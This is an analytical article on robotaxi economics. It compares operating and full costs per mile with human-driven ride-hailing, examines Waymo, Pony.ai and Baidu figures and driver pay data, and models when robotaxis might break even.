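The total for the illustrative robotaxi also includes assumed costs of 8 cents a mile for electricity, 5 cents a mile for tyres and parts, and $3,000 a year for a depot space.

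| Robotaxi cost | Per mile | Per paid mile |
|---|---|---|
| Capital charge | $0.50 | $0.83 |
| Support staff | $0.23 | $0.39 |
| Insurance | $0.15 | $0.25 |
| Electricity | $0.08 | $0.13 |
| Tyres and parts | $0.05 | $0.08 |
| Depot | $0.05 | $0.08 |
| Total | $1.06 | $1.77 |

The human driver receives $1.25 a mile, which also pays for the car. If the platform spends the same 15 cents a mile on insurance as the robotaxi's operator, ride-hailing costs $1.40 a mile, or $2.33 per paid mile. Neither total includes the app and marketing that both services need.

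The robotaxi is 56 cents, or 24%, cheaper per paid mile, which saves about $20,300 per car per year. This estimate doesn't include any savings from fewer crashes. If the platform paid nothing for insurance, the robotaxi would still be 31 cents cheaper per paid mile.

This running cost is much lower than BCG's and McKinsey's figures, mainly because it is for a mature service and excludes all the operator's central costs.

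### How $1 a mile becomes $8

The next table compares the illustrative service with a new one, whose figures are also assumed. The new service has 100 cars that cost $200,000 each and drive only 25,000 miles a year, with a safety monitor in every car. Its launch costs $22.5 million, the middle of BCG's range, spread over five years. Its central costs are $2.40 a mile, McKinsey's figure for global deployment.

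| Cost per mile | Established service, running cost | New service, full cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capital charge | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Staff | $0.23 | $1.75 |
| Insurance, electricity, parts and depot | $0.33 | $0.40 |
| City launch | Not counted | $1.80 |
| Central costs | Not counted | $2.40 |
| Total | $1.06 | $8.35 |

Launch and central costs may overlap a little, but ordinary assumptions about a young fleet are still enough to reach $8 a mile. About half of the $8.35 is running cost, and most of that comes from the expensive car, its low mileage and the monitor.

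An older McKinsey article, *The road to affordable autonomous mobility*, estimated that operators at scale could charge a sixth to an eighth as much as small rivals that build everything themselves. The two services in the table differ by a factor of 7.9. The close match is partly luck, since the inputs are assumptions, but it shows that a several-fold spread can arise without anyone having made a mistake.

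#### City launches

Most of the $15 million to $30 million that BCG estimates for a launch goes on software, connectivity and mapping. The operator has to map the same streets for 300 cars as for 3,000. If each car drives 60,000 miles a year for five years, and interest is ignored, the launch adds the following:

| Cars in the city | Miles over five years | Launch cost per mile | Launch cost per paid mile |
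|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90 million | 17 to 33 cents | 28 to 56 cents |
| 3,000 | 900 million | 1.7 to 3.3 cents | 2.8 to 5.6 cents |

With 300 cars, the most expensive launch cancels almost the whole of the illustrative robotaxi's advantage. With 3,000, it hardly matters.

Operators can't start with 3,000 cars, though. BCG finds that they add only 250 to 300 a year in each city. If an operator added 300 cars at the start of each of the five years, the fleet would drive 270 million miles over that period, and the launch would cost 6 to 11 cents a mile. Charging the whole launch to the first year's driving would instead give 83 cents to $1.67 a mile.

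#### Research

Some companies have invested more than $10 billion in research before launching commercially, according to BCG. An 8% annual return on $10 billion would be $800 million, not including repayment of the original investment.

| Cars in service | Research cost per mile |
|---|---|
| 4,500 | $2.96 |
| 20,000 | $0.67 |
| 100,000 | $0.13 |

Waymo had about 4,500 cars in October 2026. At that size, this item alone costs more than twice as much per mile as the driver in the example. An operator can ignore it when deciding whether to add a car, but investors won't fund the next developer if they expect never to recover such sums.

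BCG estimates that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles, probably across 10 to 15 cities, to reach operational break-even. That is 1,000 to 2,000 cars per city, which would take roughly three to eight years to reach at the current pace of growth.

#### Miles, staff and place

Differences in use can change a cost estimate as much as differences in price. The illustrative capital charge of $82 a day comes to $3.74 a ride if the car completes 22 rides a day, and $7.49 if it completes 11. McKinsey expected the cost per mile to differ by about 50% between a dense city such as Philadelphia and a car-dependent one such as Indianapolis, where robotaxis would drive more miles without passengers.

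Estimated staffing costs depend heavily on when the estimate was made. At the same hourly pay, a monitor in every car costs about 17 times as much per mile as remote assistance at Waymo's February 2026 staffing levels. An estimate that includes monitors applies to a service still in testing, even if passengers already pay for rides.

Operators may also have spent more than they needed to. Philipp Kampshoff of McKinsey told The Economist that companies were concentrating on safety and had not made cutting costs a priority. Early costs are therefore a poor guide to how much an operator could save if it tried.

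Location also affects cost, but consultants disagree about how much. BCG puts operating costs in China 30% to 50% below the American level, while McKinsey, in an older article, expected a saving of only 5% to 25% per trip.

### What would make the robotaxi lose

The illustrative robotaxi has a margin of 34 cents a mile over ride-hailing. Any one of these changes would use it up, if the driver's figures stayed the same:

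| Item | Illustrative case | Point at which the robotaxi loses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles paid | 60% | Below about 46% |
| Miles a year | 60,000 | Below about 39,000 |
| Cars per remote worker on duty | Waymo's February 2026 staffing | Fewer than about 3.5 |
| Price of the car | $120,000 | Above about $201,000 |
| Costs left out of the total | None | Above about $20,300 per car per year |

At Waymo's 52% share of paid miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, the robotaxi would cost $2.04 per paid mile, still less than the human driver. Several smaller setbacks together could make it cost more than the driver. For example, a $150,000 car with 52% of its miles paid and one remote worker for every ten cars would cost $2.40 per paid mile.

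The last row is the hardest for operators to satisfy. At these rates, a fleet of 4,500 cars saves about $91 million a year. That sum must cover all the operator's engineers, managers, lawyers and city launches for its full cost to match ride-hailing's. Covering the $800 million return on research alone would take the savings from about 39,000 cars.

That is why a robotaxi can be cheaper than a human driver on running cost but much more expensive on full cost. The illustrative case doesn't show which figure real companies achieve, so the next step is to check their accounts.

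### Alphabet's accounts

Alphabet includes Waymo's results in its Other Bets division. Hong reported that the division's revenue rose 8% from a year earlier to $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, while its operating loss grew from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion.

The division's quarterly loss works out to $315 per Waymo ride, assuming half a million rides a week, or 6.5 million a quarter. That figure is not the cost of a ride, or even Waymo's loss on one.

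Alphabet says that Other Bets combines several businesses and earns its revenue mainly from autonomous transport and internet services. Waymo probably earns well under half of that revenue. Sacra's February 2026 estimate of Waymo's revenue, cited in Asplund's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, comes to $89 million a quarter. If each ride still brought in about $17, half a million rides a week would bring in about $110 million a quarter, or 30% of the division's revenue. Alphabet does not separate Waymo's costs from those of the other businesses.

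Much of Waymo's spending is unrelated to its current passengers. In February, it was planning to enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026. At BCG's prices, 20 launches would cost $300 million to $600 million, or $75 million to $150 million a quarter. That is only 4% to 7% of the division's quarterly loss. Research and the other businesses presumably account for a large part of the rest.

BCG's estimate of $8 a mile is consistent with the division's accounts, but a much lower estimate would be too. The division's revenue and loss together imply spending of $2.42 billion in the quarter. Waymo's cars were driving about 6 million miles a week in late November, or 78 million miles a quarter at that rate. At $8 a mile, those miles would cost $624 million, about a quarter of the division's spending.

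Waymo's estimated revenue of $110 million a quarter comes to about $1.40 for every mile its cars drive. If its running cost were $1.06 a mile, as in the illustrative case, each extra car would help to pay for research, but at $8 a mile each would lose about $6.60 a mile. Alphabet's published results are consistent with either cost, so the division's loss does not show whether Waymo's cars are cheaper to run than Uber's drivers.

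### Chinese reports of breaking even

The best evidence that robotaxis can cover their running costs comes from China. Pony.ai announced in November 2025 that its newest cars had broken even across Guangzhou two weeks after starting commercial service there, with 23 orders per car per day (Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Gen-7 Robotaxi Achieves Major Profitability Milestone*). Two weeks is too short to learn much about repairs or how long the cars last.

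The company's report for Shenzhen covers a full month. In February 2026 each car there earned an average of 338 yuan a day, about $50, from 23 orders. *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*, the company's own announcement, lists the costs it set against that revenue:

- depreciation of the car and its driving equipment
- charging and maintenance
- remote operations and other labour
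- insurance
- parking and network infrastructure

That is nearly all of the running cost, including the support staff and insurance that sceptics often suspect operators of leaving out. Pony.ai has one remote worker for every 30 cars, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's 7th-Generation Robotaxi Achieves Profitability in Shenzhen*. Its insurance premium per car has fallen to about 40% of a human-driven taxi's, from about 50% in 2025, according to the company's third-quarter results.

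The list includes depreciation but not interest. If a car cost $40,000 and lasted five years, depreciation would be $8,000 a year, while an annual capital charge that included interest at 8% would be $10,018. A car that broke even before interest would therefore lose $5.50 a day after it, or 11% of its revenue.

The estimate also depends on the assumed life of the car, which Gasgoo gives as 600,000 kilometres, or 373,000 miles. At 60,000 miles a year, the car would take more than six years to cover that distance. If its computers became obsolete after five years, Pony.ai would be understating depreciation on the $40,000 car by about $4 a day.

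February was also a favourable month because it included the Chinese New Year holiday, when orders reached 26 per car per day. Pony.ai's cars across China had averaged 15 rides a day for most of 2025. At 15 rides and the same revenue per ride, a Shenzhen car would earn 220 yuan a day, 35% less than in February. The company says it aims to keep results per car around their current level as the fleet grows, but that will be harder if new cars compete with existing ones for passengers.

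The claim is still plausible despite these objections, though the budget is tight. A $40,000 car would cost about $27 a day in capital charges, leaving $23 for everything else. At Chinese wages of $6 an hour, one remote worker for every 30 cars would take up less than $5 of that.

Pony.ai's central operating expenses were $76.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to 潮涌AI. Spread over all 2,768 robotaxis, that is about $300 per car per day, six times what a Shenzhen car earned in February. This overstates the cost of the robotaxis, because some of the money goes on driverless trucks. If the company had 50,000 cars and the same expenses, the cost would be $17 per car per day.

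Pony.ai needs 40,000 to 50,000 robotaxis before its cash flow turns positive, according to 青橙财经's *营收翻倍、亏损率腰斩，但小马智行还有硬仗要打* (2026). The article puts the company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) at only 16.9% in the first half of 2026. It also notes that partners who own some of the cars bear part of the losses, so even the company's full accounts omit some of the cost of its rides.

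Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue includes cars it delivers to partners, as 每经网 reported, so dividing it by rides would overstate what passengers pay. A fall in the value of securities enlarged the third-quarter net loss of 914 million yuan, so the operating loss is the better guide. For 2025, Caixin Global (2026) reports robotaxi revenue of 116 million yuan and an adjusted net loss of 1.2 billion yuan for the whole company.

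Baidu has made a similar claim. In the fourth quarter of 2025, it reported 3.4 million driverless rides and "improved unit economics", meaning better results per vehicle. In the next quarter, its Apollo Go service provided 3.2 million rides and broke even per vehicle in its largest Chinese city, according to BestHub's *Baidu AI Revenue Jumps 49% in Q1, Robotaxi Hits Break‑Even Milestone*. That result does not cover all of Baidu's research, management and headquarters costs, and the largest city is probably the most favourable place in the network.

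A robotaxi breaks even when its fares cover its running cost. It can do so without being cheaper than a human driver. Pony.ai calls its service premium, and passengers who like a quiet, predictable ride may pay extra for it. According to The Economist, every robotaxi service was losing money in late 2025. The Chinese reports contradict this if The Economist meant individual cars rather than companies.

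### Uber's claim about current fares

Uber makes the most direct claim for robotaxis outside China. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the agreements Uber was signing with robotaxi companies would have "healthy economics", which he defined as positive, at scale and based on what riders pay now (Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026)). If he is right, robotaxis can become profitable without higher fares.

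Khosrowshahi was describing what the contracts should earn "at scale", once far more cars are on the road. He said in the same answer that Uber launches new products at lower margins and improves them over time, and that he expected robotaxis to follow that pattern.

Khosrowshahi was also talking mainly about Uber's share. If a rider pays $20, and Uber keeps $4 and spends $3 on the ride, Uber earns $1 whether the robotaxi company spends $12 or $50 to provide it. He said the margins were fair to Uber's robotaxi partners too, but Uber can't know all of their costs, and it has a reason to reassure investors who fear that robotaxis will replace it.

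Balaji Krishnamurthy, then Uber's incoming finance chief, said on the call that the company would buy some vehicles itself in the first few years, until other investors took over. A commission that looks profitable could look worse once the capital charge on those cars is deducted.

Uber's claim is still useful evidence that running costs can fall below current fares, though it gives no cost per mile. Uber knows its own fares and contract terms better than any outside analyst, and it is committing money to those contracts.

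### What fares reveal

Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected fares in the San Francisco area in late 2025. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reported the averages:

| Service | Average fare | Human driver in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | No |
| Uber | $17.47 | Yes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | Yes |
| Tesla | $8.17 | Yes, as a safety driver |

Waymo rides cost 13% more than Uber and 27% more than Lyft. Waymo's prices had fallen since Obi's first survey in June 2025, while Uber's and Lyft's had risen. Zoox rides could also cost more than an Uber, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (August 2026).

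Tesla's robotaxi fares were far lower than ride-hailing fares, but they reflect how much Tesla was willing to spend to attract passengers rather than what the rides cost to provide. Molla, in *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo*, notes that Tesla's Bay Area cars operated with a driver. At two rides an hour, $8.17 fares bring in $16.34. That is less than a driver's hourly pay at California's 2026 minimum wage of $16.90, and Tesla must also pay for the car. Axios judged that Tesla was probably subsidising its rides.

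Waymo's higher fare doesn't prove that its costs are higher than Uber's. A company with few cars and many willing riders can charge as much as those riders will pay, and some passengers prefer to ride without a driver. BCG says most operators currently keep fares below their operating costs, so even the highest fare in a city can be below cost.

Fares per mile also vary too much between places to use as a national benchmark. Obi (2026) put Tesla's average at $1.99 per kilometre, or $3.20 a mile. With an average fare of $8.17, a typical Tesla ride was probably about 2.6 miles. If the other services' rides were the same length, Lyft charged about $6 a mile, Uber nearly $7 and Waymo nearly $8.

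Those fares are two to three times the $2 to $3 a mile BCG gives for ride-hailing. Short trips in an expensive city cost more per mile, because the driver still has to reach the passenger and wait at the kerb. A robotaxi that costs $7 a mile would be far more expensive than BCG's average but roughly level with an Uber on a short ride across San Francisco, if both figures count paid miles.

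## How wages and vehicle prices shift the balance over time

An early robotaxi costs 2.3 to 4.5 times as much as ride-hailing, according to BCG's figures. How long such a gap lasts depends on how quickly robotaxis get cheaper and on whether human drivers cost more or less in the meantime.

### The time to break-even

Suppose a robotaxi costs R per mile today and a human-driven taxi costs H. If the robotaxi's cost falls at a steady rate a, and the human cost rises at a steady rate b, then after t years they are R × e^(−at) and H × e^(bt), where e is about 2.718. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time to break-even:

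t = ln(R ÷ H) ÷ (a + b)

If robotaxis cost twice as much as human-driven taxis today, the two costs will be equal after t = ln(2) ÷ (a + b) years, where a is the logarithmic rate at which robotaxi cost falls and b is the logarithmic rate at which human-driven cost rises. A fall of 10% a year gives a = −ln(0.90) = 0.105, and a rise of 3% a year gives b = ln(1.03) = 0.030, so t is 0.693 ÷ 0.135, or about five years. If human-driven cost instead falls by 3% a year, b is −0.030 and t is about nine years.

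| Robotaxi's cost today, relative to human cost | Human cost rises 3% a year | Human cost stays flat | Human cost falls 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.0 years | 3.8 years | 5.4 years |
| 2 times | 5.1 years | 6.6 years | 9.3 years |
| 4.5 times | 11.1 years | 14.3 years | 20.1 years |

If human cost fell by 10% a year too, robotaxis would never catch up.

The crossover time also depends on which costs R includes. Counting only running costs, the illustrative robotaxi is already 24% cheaper than ride-hailing, so the formula gives a negative time, which means the lines have already crossed. The young service in the previous section has a full cost of $8.35 a mile, about six times the human cost of $1.40, and would take about 13 years to match it.

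Real costs don't fall at a steady rate. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) forecasts that the cost of a driverless truck in America will fall from $8.56 a mile in 2025 to $2.03 in 2035, while that of a human-driven truck rises from $2.55 to $2.84. If both costs changed at constant rates, they would break even in about 2033, but Goldman Sachs expects this in 2028. The driverless truck's cost would therefore have to fall by about a third every year until 2028, then by less than 4% a year until 2035.

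### Why the hardware gets cheaper

As manufacturers gain experience, they waste less material, redesign parts and negotiate better prices from suppliers. Engineers often summarise this with a learning curve, in which each doubling of the total number of units ever built reduces the unit cost by the same percentage.

Savings come fastest early on the curve because doubling a small total takes fewer cars. A company that has built 4,000 cars needs only 4,000 more, while one that has built a million needs another million. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the yearly fall in cost shrinks, much as it does in the truck forecast.

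Waymo plans to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000, which is 2.3 doublings of production if the fleet roughly matches the number built. Assuming each doubling saves 15%, the cost of the driving equipment would fall by 31%. The base vehicle is an ordinary electric car that manufacturers already know how to build, so this calculation holds its price constant. Gary Black estimates that an Ojai's base vehicle costs $40,000 and everything Waymo adds costs $34,000. A 31% cut in the added part would save about $10,700 per robotaxi, or 7 cents per paid mile, and lower the total price by only 14%.

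Chinese prices have already fallen a long way. Baidu's fifth-generation car cost 480,000 yuan (about $72,000), and its successor, the RT6, costs 204,600 yuan, or 57% less. The broker Shenwan Hongyuan estimated what each generation means for a day's work, according to the Chinese motoring blog AutocarMax, in *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业”* (2026):

| Baidu robotaxi, yuan per day | Fifth generation | Sixth generation | Seventh generation |
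|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the car | 480,000 | 200,000 | 180,000 |
| Total cost | 575 | 294 | 254 |
| Of which labour | 230 | 77 | Not given |
| Revenue from 20 rides | 240 | 288 | 320 |
| Profit or loss | −335 | −6 | 66 |

(The first row is the purchase price, not a daily cost.)

Daily cost fell by 56% over the three generations, but the profit in the last column also depends on a higher fare. The broker assumed a fare of 1.5 yuan a kilometre for the oldest car and 2 yuan for the newest. At 1.5 yuan, the newest car would lose 14 yuan a day. Fares could easily fall instead if several companies ran cheap robotaxis on the same streets.

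Goldman Sachs expects depreciation in the United States to fall from about 35 cents a mile in 2025 to 14 cents in 2035. This decline of nearly 9% a year is close to the 10% in the example, but it applies only to the vehicle.

### Why drivers tend to get more expensive

Wages in the wider economy rise over the long run because workers produce more per hour. Taxi drivers' productivity has grown little, if at all, since driving a passenger five miles across town takes about as long as it did decades ago. Taxi firms still have to compete for workers with employers whose productivity has grown, so they have to raise wages, which makes each ride more expensive to provide. This is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s using examples from the performing arts, such as a string quartet, which still needs four players.

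Recent figures fit the theory only loosely. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy*, from a firm that collects data from gig drivers, put average gross pay at $15.78 a trip, up 7.6% in a year. But that was the first time average pay had passed its 2021 peak, so drivers had gone five years without a lasting rise, even before adjusting for inflation. A shift towards premium rides may also have raised the average, and pay per trip can rise without any increase in pay per hour.

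Drivers' pay can also fall when many new drivers join. Li and colleagues noted that median hourly earnings in New York dropped from $25.78 in September 2016 to $22.90 in October 2017. The four largest platforms had added 80,000 drivers. The cost disease pushes wages up over decades, but an influx of new workers can easily outweigh it for a year or two.

Three per cent may therefore be too high for b. Goldman Sachs forecasts that the cost of human-driven trucks will rise by only 1.1% a year, partly because of wages. At that rate, the example would take six years instead of five.

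Rising wages affect robotaxis too, because people still clean and repair them. Staff account for 23 cents of the illustrative robotaxi's cost of $1.06 a mile. If their wages rise by 3% a year while every other cost falls by 10% a year, the total falls by an average of only 6.5% a year over the first five years.

### Why human cost might fall instead

When robotaxis take rides, drivers wait longer between passengers and earn less per hour. Some quit for other work, which leaves more rides for the rest. Those with few alternatives stay and accept lower pay, down to their reservation wage, the least they will work for.

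How far drivers' hourly pay falls depends on how readily they leave. The data firm YipitData estimated that robotaxis took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, as reported in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Suppose human drivers lose 15% of their total income as a result. If their total hours fall by 2% for every 1% fall in hourly pay, hourly pay falls by about 5%. If their hours fall by only 0.5% for every 1%, it falls by about 10%.

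*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026), a study of an experiment at Lyft, found that drivers spent more time online when the company guaranteed their earnings and showed them more clearly what they would make. This suggests that drivers respond to pay, but a driver who works extra hours for a guarantee may not be able to cut back when pay falls, particularly if they have a car loan to repay.

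The reservation wage also limits how long pay can keep falling. The driver in the earlier example, who now earns $25 an hour, needs $23.40 to cover every cost, or $19 if they ignore the car's capital charge. If pay falls 3% a year, it reaches $23.40 in a little over two years and $19 in nine. The nine-year answer holds only if drivers ignore the capital charge the whole time. If pay falls to $23.40 and stays there, a robotaxi that costs twice as much today breaks even in about seven years.

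Cheap robotaxis could also enlarge the market. The University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2026) described research in which a newcomer such as Waymo sets low fares and Uber and Lyft have to match or undercut them. The low fares attract people from other transport, which gives human drivers more rides to share, but at lower fares. The researchers also found that congestion and waiting times often increased.

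#### The dispute in Atlanta

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived in June 2025, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). In August 2026 the union asked the city council for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, to pay for training and grants for displaced drivers. It also wants to keep robotaxis from picking up passengers at the airport.

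The union has no aggregated data, but its members share screenshots of their earnings in a WhatsApp group. Its representative, Liza Ramsey, acknowledged that petrol, insurance and maintenance costs could also have contributed.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that drivers in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money" and that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers there, partly to protect existing drivers' earnings. A month earlier, he had told analysts that more drivers were joining in markets with robotaxis, according to Jain (2026), in *Uber CEO Says Waymo Rollout ‘Not Impacting’ Business*. The two statements about recruitment are hard to reconcile unless he meant different cities or periods.

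Both sides could be right about the people they have in mind. If the worst-paid drivers leave, average pay goes up even when nobody gets a rise. Something similar happened to taxi drivers when ride-hailing arrived. Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, in *Driving the Gig Economy*, found that low-earning drivers became more likely to quit, while high earners mostly stayed. Both groups lost earnings in cities that did not limit the number of taxis, but the losses were smaller or absent in more heavily regulated cities.

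Slower recruitment may not protect drivers. In Li and colleagues' model, capping the number of drivers lowers their pay because the platform can recruit a smaller workforce more cheaply and keep the difference. But the model describes a cap imposed on a healthy market, while Uber is adjusting to rides lost to robotaxis.

#### Independent data

Gridwise has published three comparisons of cities with and without robotaxis, and they do not all point the same way.

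| Period | Finding |
|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay fell 3.8% in Phoenix, 4.7% in Los Angeles, 5.3% in Austin and 6.9% in San Francisco |
| 2024 to 2025 | Hourly pay fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, but not in Atlanta or Austin, and rose about 2% nationally |
| Second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | Drivers in San Francisco earned 16% more per quarter |

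The first row comes from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. The second, from Gridwise (2026), partly supports Uber, since Atlanta and Austin are the two cities where passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber. But trips per hour fell 5.3% across the five cities, about twice the national drop of 2.6%. The Rideshare Guy also cites figures from Solo, another earnings app, showing that gig workers' hourly pay rose in Atlanta in 2025 while it fell 2% nationally.

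San Francisco's 16% is harder to interpret, because a driver can earn more per quarter by working longer. In Los Angeles, by contrast, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise's analysis, reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

The clearest change is in the fee platforms keep from each trip. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* found that the median fee in the five cities fell from $2.61 to $2.25 in two years, while the national figure rose 19% to $3.54. San Francisco's median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64, while its median fare stayed at $16.95. Average bonuses in the five cities nearly tripled, to $1.43 a trip. Gridwise says it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other influences on these markets.

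If robotaxis did cause the change, Uber and Lyft have so far absorbed much of the effect of competition in San Francisco themselves. They have only $1.64 a trip left, so any large cut in fares would have to come from insurance or drivers' pay.

Atlanta's drivers are therefore probably getting fewer trips per hour, as the union says, but the available averages do not show that their hourly pay has fallen. The fee they propose would affect the cost comparison more than most changes in wages. On a 3.6-mile ride, it would add 14 to 28 cents per paid mile, which is a quarter to a half of the illustrative robotaxi's advantage.

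### What else moves the date

In the next table, a robotaxi starts at $2.80 a mile, twice the $1.40 for ride-hailing with a human driver. The car costs $200,000 and drives 25,000 miles a year, so its capital charge is $2.00 a mile. Staff add 40 cents a mile, with one remote worker for every ten cars, and everything else adds another 40 cents. The robotaxi's cost then falls by 10% a year, while the cost of ride-hailing rises by 3% a year.

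| Change | Years to break-even |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| Interest at 12% instead of 8% | 5.7 |
| Operator scraps the car after three years instead of five | 7.6 |
| Three cars per remote worker instead of ten | 6.0 |
| Car drives 50,000 miles a year | 1.9 |
| Drivers earn $35 an hour and support pay rises in proportion | 3.3 |
| Drivers earn $12.50 an hour and support pay falls in proportion | 9.0 |

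Mileage matters most. An operator that doubles the use of its cars gains more than three years, without any progress in hardware.

If next year's car is much cheaper and needs less human help, an operator may retire this year's before it has paid for itself. Waymo will also be paying off its Jaguars long after it has stopped buying them, so forecasts based on the price of a new robotaxi will predict lower fleet costs too early.

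Interest has a smaller effect, although lenders may be slow to treat robotaxis as ordinary vehicles. Waymo had to pledge its intellectual property as security for its $5 billion loan in October, according to *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (汽车之心, 2026).

The number of vehicles each remote worker oversees has already risen faster than some forecasts assume. Goldman Sachs estimates six vehicles per human supervisor today and 26 in 2035. Waymo had 43 cars per remote agent in February 2026, and Pony.ai's ratio has risen from 20 to 30, according to 定焦One's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026). Either Goldman Sachs counts more kinds of staff or its 2035 figure is already out of date.

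Regulators can limit how many cars each remote worker supervises. AutocarMax reports that China requires at least one remote safety worker for every three cars, which matches the fall in Baidu's labour cost from 230 yuan to 77. With 30 cars per worker, labour would cost about 8 yuan, and the sixth-generation car's daily loss of 6 yuan would become a profit of 63.

### Wages in three kinds of place

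Removing a driver saves little where drivers earn little. The most that an operator should pay for a robotaxi, over the price of an ordinary car, is:

Highest price premium = (driver's yearly take-home pay − yearly support staff) ÷ capital charge per dollar of price

In the table, the driver's pay is what remains after car costs. The table assumes 3,000 service hours and 60,000 miles a year, and a five-year vehicle life. It also assumes that support staff cost 23 cents a mile in the United States, scaled to local wages elsewhere.

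| | American city | Chinese city | Low-wage country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's take-home pay per hour | $22 | $3 | $1.50 |
| Remote worker's pay per hour | $30 | $6 | $2 |
| Interest rate | 8% | 8% | 14% |
| Yearly saving after support staff | $52,200 | $6,240 | $3,580 |
| Highest price premium | $208,000 | $25,000 | $12,000 |

The American wage is close to what HR&A Advisors found in three cities. At that wage, even a $200,000 Jaguar passes this test if it is as busy as assumed in the table.

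The Chinese wage is based on a driver with nine years' experience who took home a little over 200 yuan a day (行业报告研究院, *一台没有方向盘的车，撞上了一群靠方向盘吃饭的人*, 2026), with an assumed ten-hour day. Kunming's transport authority put the total cost of a ride-hailing car at 1.1 to 1.3 yuan a kilometre. Depreciation, electricity, insurance, maintenance, commission and small expenses come to 1.0 yuan, which leaves 0.1 to 0.3 yuan for the driver's labour and empty driving. That is 2 to 7 cents a mile, compared with $1.10 for the American driver.

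Robotaxis can still compete in China because the cars are cheap. Domestic models cost 200,000 to 230,000 yuan, compared with 150,000 for the ordinary car in Kunming's calculation. The difference is $7,500 to $12,000, well within the limit of $25,000. Robotaxis there also complete more rides. In Shenzhen, Baidu's cars average 23 a day and human drivers 13, according to 行业报告研究院.

AutocarMax compares a human-driven car at 1.4 yuan a kilometre with a robotaxi at about 0.8, a broker's estimate of the eventual minimum. At 100,000 kilometres a year, the robotaxi would save 60,000 yuan. The same broker's figure for a robotaxi without a safety operator is 1.13 yuan, which reduces the annual saving to 27,000 yuan.

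In the low-wage country, the robotaxi fails. Morgan Stanley expects the parts for a Chinese-made robotaxi to cost $35,000 to $40,000 in 2027, according to Chen (2026), in *China’s lower tech costs poised to accelerate global robotaxi market*. If drivers there use $12,000 cars, the premium is at least $23,000, nearly twice what the saving can support. (Morgan Stanley's forecast is higher than what Chinese companies say their cars already cost, so one of them is probably leaving something out or counting something extra.)

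BCG expects emerging economies to lag, perhaps until after 2040, because of low wages and weaker infrastructure. On price alone, the date would be earlier, since a car that cost $35,000 and got 10% cheaper each year would pass the test in about three and a half years. But most of that price is for an ordinary electric car, which will get cheaper more slowly than its sensors, and local wages could stay low.

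Fares matter as well as wages. WeRide, a Chinese developer, is close to breaking even in the Middle East, according to 汽车之心. A company can do well where drivers' wages are low if passengers pay high enough fares.

### Forecasts for 2035

| Forecaster | Cost in 2035 | Dollars a mile | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 80 US cents a kilometre | $1.29 | Operator at full scale in the United States |
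| McKinsey | About $1.30 a vehicle mile | $1.30 | Vehicle, local and central costs |
| Goldman Sachs | Under $1 a mile | Under $1 | Direct costs of a company that builds and runs its own cars |

BCG's and McKinsey's estimates are further apart than they seem. McKinsey's $1.30 is the cost per mile driven, whether or not a passenger is paying. If 60% of miles are paid, that comes to $2.17 per paid mile, which is within the $2 to $3 that ride-hailing costs now. BCG's 80 cents appears to be the cost over paid distance only, because BCG also gives it as the future fare.

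McKinsey's total of $1.30 is also lower than its component forecasts imply. It expects costs to fall by about 85% for vehicles and global deployment, and by about 70% for local operations. Applied to today's $8.20, those cuts leave $1.85. The article does not explain the difference. Philipp Kampshoff of McKinsey was still using nearly the same numbers in 2026, about $8 today and $1.32 by 2035, according to All About Industries. *Robotaxis* (Kunde, 2026) reported in November that the firm's newest study puts the global market at up to $430 billion in 2035. That is a revenue forecast, so it doesn't show whether a driverless ride will be cheaper than one with a human driver.

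Goldman Sachs's figure is lowest partly because it leaves out corporate expenses such as research.

BCG expects robotaxis to break even against projected fares in about seven years, with 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles. The formula gives a similar answer. Costs must fall by 18% to 25% a year to get from $5–$10 a kilometre now to 80 cents in 2035. At those rates, robotaxis would match today's ride-hailing cost of $2 to $3 a mile in five to seven years, even if the cost of human-driven rides stayed flat. The forecast is internally consistent, but it depends on costs falling for nine years at about twice the rate in the earlier examples.

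BCG's forecast of 350,000 robotaxis in the United States by 2035 depends on faster growth. At the current pace of up to 300 extra cars per city each year, reaching that number would take about 130 cities, all starting now. BCG expects operators to expand faster and the cost of entering a city to halve within a decade.

Forecasts of fleet size differ more than forecasts of cost. BCG expects 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis worldwide in 2035, and Goldman Sachs expects about 6 million. Fleet size affects vehicle cost through the learning curve, because a manufacturer that builds fewer cars has fewer chances to make them cheaper.

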